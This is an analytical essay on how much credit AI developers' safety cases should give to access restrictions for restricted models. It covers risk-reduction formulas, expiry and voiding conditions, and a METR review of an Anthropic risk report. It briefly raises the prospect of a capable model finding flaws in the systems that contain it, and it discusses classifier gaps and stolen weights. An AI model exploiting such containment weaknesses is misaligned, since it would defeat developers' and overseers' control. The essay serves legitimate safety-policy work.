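Chemical and nuclear engineers have long had to decide how far to trust barriers that depend on people following instructions. Many chemical companies use layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, set out in a 2001 book. Analysts credit a barrier only if it can stop the accident by itself, is independent of the other barriers and of whatever started the accident, and can be audited.

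Under this method, a worker's response to an alarm usually counts for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes the worker fails at least one time in ten. Training, written procedures and warning signs normally get no separate credit, because they make other barriers work better but cannot stop an accident that has already begun.

Nuclear analysts also reduce the credit when the same people are responsible for several steps. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann gave formulas for the chance that someone fails at a task after failing at the previous one. If the task has a failure rate *N* on its own and the two are moderately dependent, the chance becomes:

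> **(1 + 6N) ÷ 7**

For a task that people get wrong 10% of the time, this formula gives 23%, and the formula for high dependence gives 55%. Two checks by the same team would then both fail between 2.3% and 5.5% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if the checks were independent. The commission's later guidance suggests that analysts should not claim a combined chance of human error below about one in 100,000, however many checks they list. Britain's nuclear regulator sets a similar general limit on claims about common-cause failure.

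Restricted deployment depends heavily on barriers of this kind. Under the chemical industry's standard, terms of use and a ticked box about insider controls would get no credit by themselves. Vetting, or staff who follow up alerts, might get credit for a tenfold reduction if somebody had tested them. The worked example's 0.02 for approved users is a 50-fold reduction from the public's 1, so with vetting capped at tenfold, the remaining fivefold would have to come from having fewer users. A technical control, such as a server that rejects requests from unapproved addresses, could get more credit.

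These limits may be too generous for AI. They are based mostly on accidents, in which a worker misses an alarm more or less by chance. An attacker looks for the weakest barrier and keeps exploiting it, so a check that fails 10% of the time on average may fail every time against someone who has found the gap.

### Rules for crediting restriction

Developers should give credit separately for each threat, because an overall figure such as "90% safer" would hide the differences between them. For example, Anthropic's controls on model weights could earn a lot of credit against a criminal group and none against a foreign intelligence service, which the company does not claim to stop.

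A safety case should give no credit to an access restriction that nobody has tried to break. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that evidence from access controls is strongest when testers attack them regularly. It adds that the argument becomes much harder to sustain once a model is better than people at software and cybersecurity, because the model may find flaws in the systems that contain it. Giving no credit underestimates untested restrictions, which still keep some people out, but it is a sensible rule because the developer can earn the credit by running the test, and outsiders do not have to argue about how well an untested restriction might work.

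The case has to cover partners' systems as well as the developer's own. The developer has to find out who at each cloud host, vendor and customer can reach the model, and test those routes. Partners also need information from the developer. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into a case for their own product, but that developers do not currently provide one. If a partner knew the developer was relying on keys expiring daily, for example, it could at least report that its own keys lasted a year.

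Every safety case should have an expiry date, because approved users change, attackers learn, and the lead over rivals shrinks. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, a case for a restricted cyber model should probably last no more than four months. After that, the developer should have to renew the argument with new evidence or end the deployment.

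Some events should void a safety case before it expires. These could include an outsider gaining access to the model, the discovery that a platform is running the model without its classifiers, a partner losing control of its keys, or more users than the case allowed for. Staff would then have to limit access further or pause it until they had written a new case.

In its February report, Anthropic listed assumptions it was monitoring, but did not say which findings would invalidate its conclusion. As one check, it sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to make sure the classifiers blocked the same content. This was a good test, but it evidently did not cover the contractors' platforms. If the report had said that a gap in the classifiers' coverage would invalidate its conclusion, the February risk rating would have lapsed in April, when Anthropic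 discovered the gap on those platforms, instead of standing until August.

Finally, the developer should plan as if restriction has already failed. It should estimate the harm if the model became as available as a general release, and decide in advance who would revoke keys, warn the makers of vulnerable software and inform governments. The estimate also shows how reliable the restriction has to be. If *p* is the chance that it fails completely, then in the worked example:

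> **Expected risk = (1 − p) × 0.09 + p × 1.05**

A developer willing to accept a total of 0.15 would need to show that *p* is below about 6%. With looser safeguards the total is already 0.17, so even perfect reliability would not be enough.

Applying the rules together can shrink the credit considerably. If looser safeguards raise the shares of both approved users and intruders fivefold, and there is a 5% chance of complete failure, the expected risk is 0.29, so the 12-fold reduction falls to less than fourfold. The reduction could be smaller still, because the version that escaped might lack the safeguards of a public release.

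### METR's review of an Anthropic argument

Developers find it hard to see the weak points in their own arguments, as an outside review showed in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

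Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

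Five employees at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never said so directly. METR also objected to a gap in the reasoning, since AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the research itself.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a risky field of research. If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed. A restricted model has less of this outside evidence, so the developer's own argument has to be stronger.

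Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it did not use the veto or remove anything. METR did not review the chapters on biological and chemical weapons. Those chapters covered trusted users and classifiers, and contained the rating that Anthropic later had to correct. An outside reviewer of a restricted model should also examine the access controls, and should be free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

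### Objections to discounting

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are invented. Anthropic's August report divided risk into similar parts, and the blogger thezvi called the result an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only if somebody can measure the terms. This objection is serious because if the three figures for the restricted model could each be ten times too high or too low, the reduction in the worked example could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 112-fold.

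Nobody should therefore cite the 12-fold figure as a finding. But whatever the exact figures are, restricting customers cannot remove the risk of theft, and looser safeguards can cancel out the benefit of having fewer users. The calculation also shows which measurement would be most useful next. Developers who avoid numbers still have to guess, and a phrase such as "very low" makes the guess harder to check, as the survey of Anthropic's staff illustrates. They would do better to publish ranges and say where each one comes from.

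Another objection is that discounting could push developers towards general release. A company that gets little credit for restricting a model may decide that restriction isn't worth the lost sales and the work of vetting. But general release needs a safety case too, and in most versions of the example that case is much weaker. Restriction also preserves options that a developer would lose by publishing the weights, as Toh and Jain argue.

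The objection is stronger when the public version would have strong classifiers and the restricted version weak ones. In that case, general release through an API may be safer, and the developer should acknowledge this in its safety case. This does not justify offering both versions. If the public version adds 0.10, approved users 0.10, intruders 0.02 and stolen weights 0.05, the total is 0.27, more than either release alone. A developer can also choose fewer partners, tighter safeguards for them, or no release.

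In its February report, Anthropic considered added risk and also the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The latter can stay high even when one more model adds almost nothing. A safety case that counted only added risk would have to accept the argument that rivals' models make the remaining risk irrelevant, because an attacker who cannot get one model will use another.

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could collectively weaken standards by measuring risk against their competitors. If five developers release models in turn and each accepts 10% more risk than the one before, the fifth accepts 46% more than the first, though none has made a large change. The comparison also has to cover the specific danger being restricted. For example, the release of Kimi K3 was not a good reason to stop restricting exploit writing, because the model lagged far behind in that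 skill.

If an equally dangerous model is available to everyone, restriction does little to prevent misuse, and the developer should remove the credit for it from its safety case. The developer may then be right to give more defenders access. But the safety case must still fully cover harm from the model's own actions.
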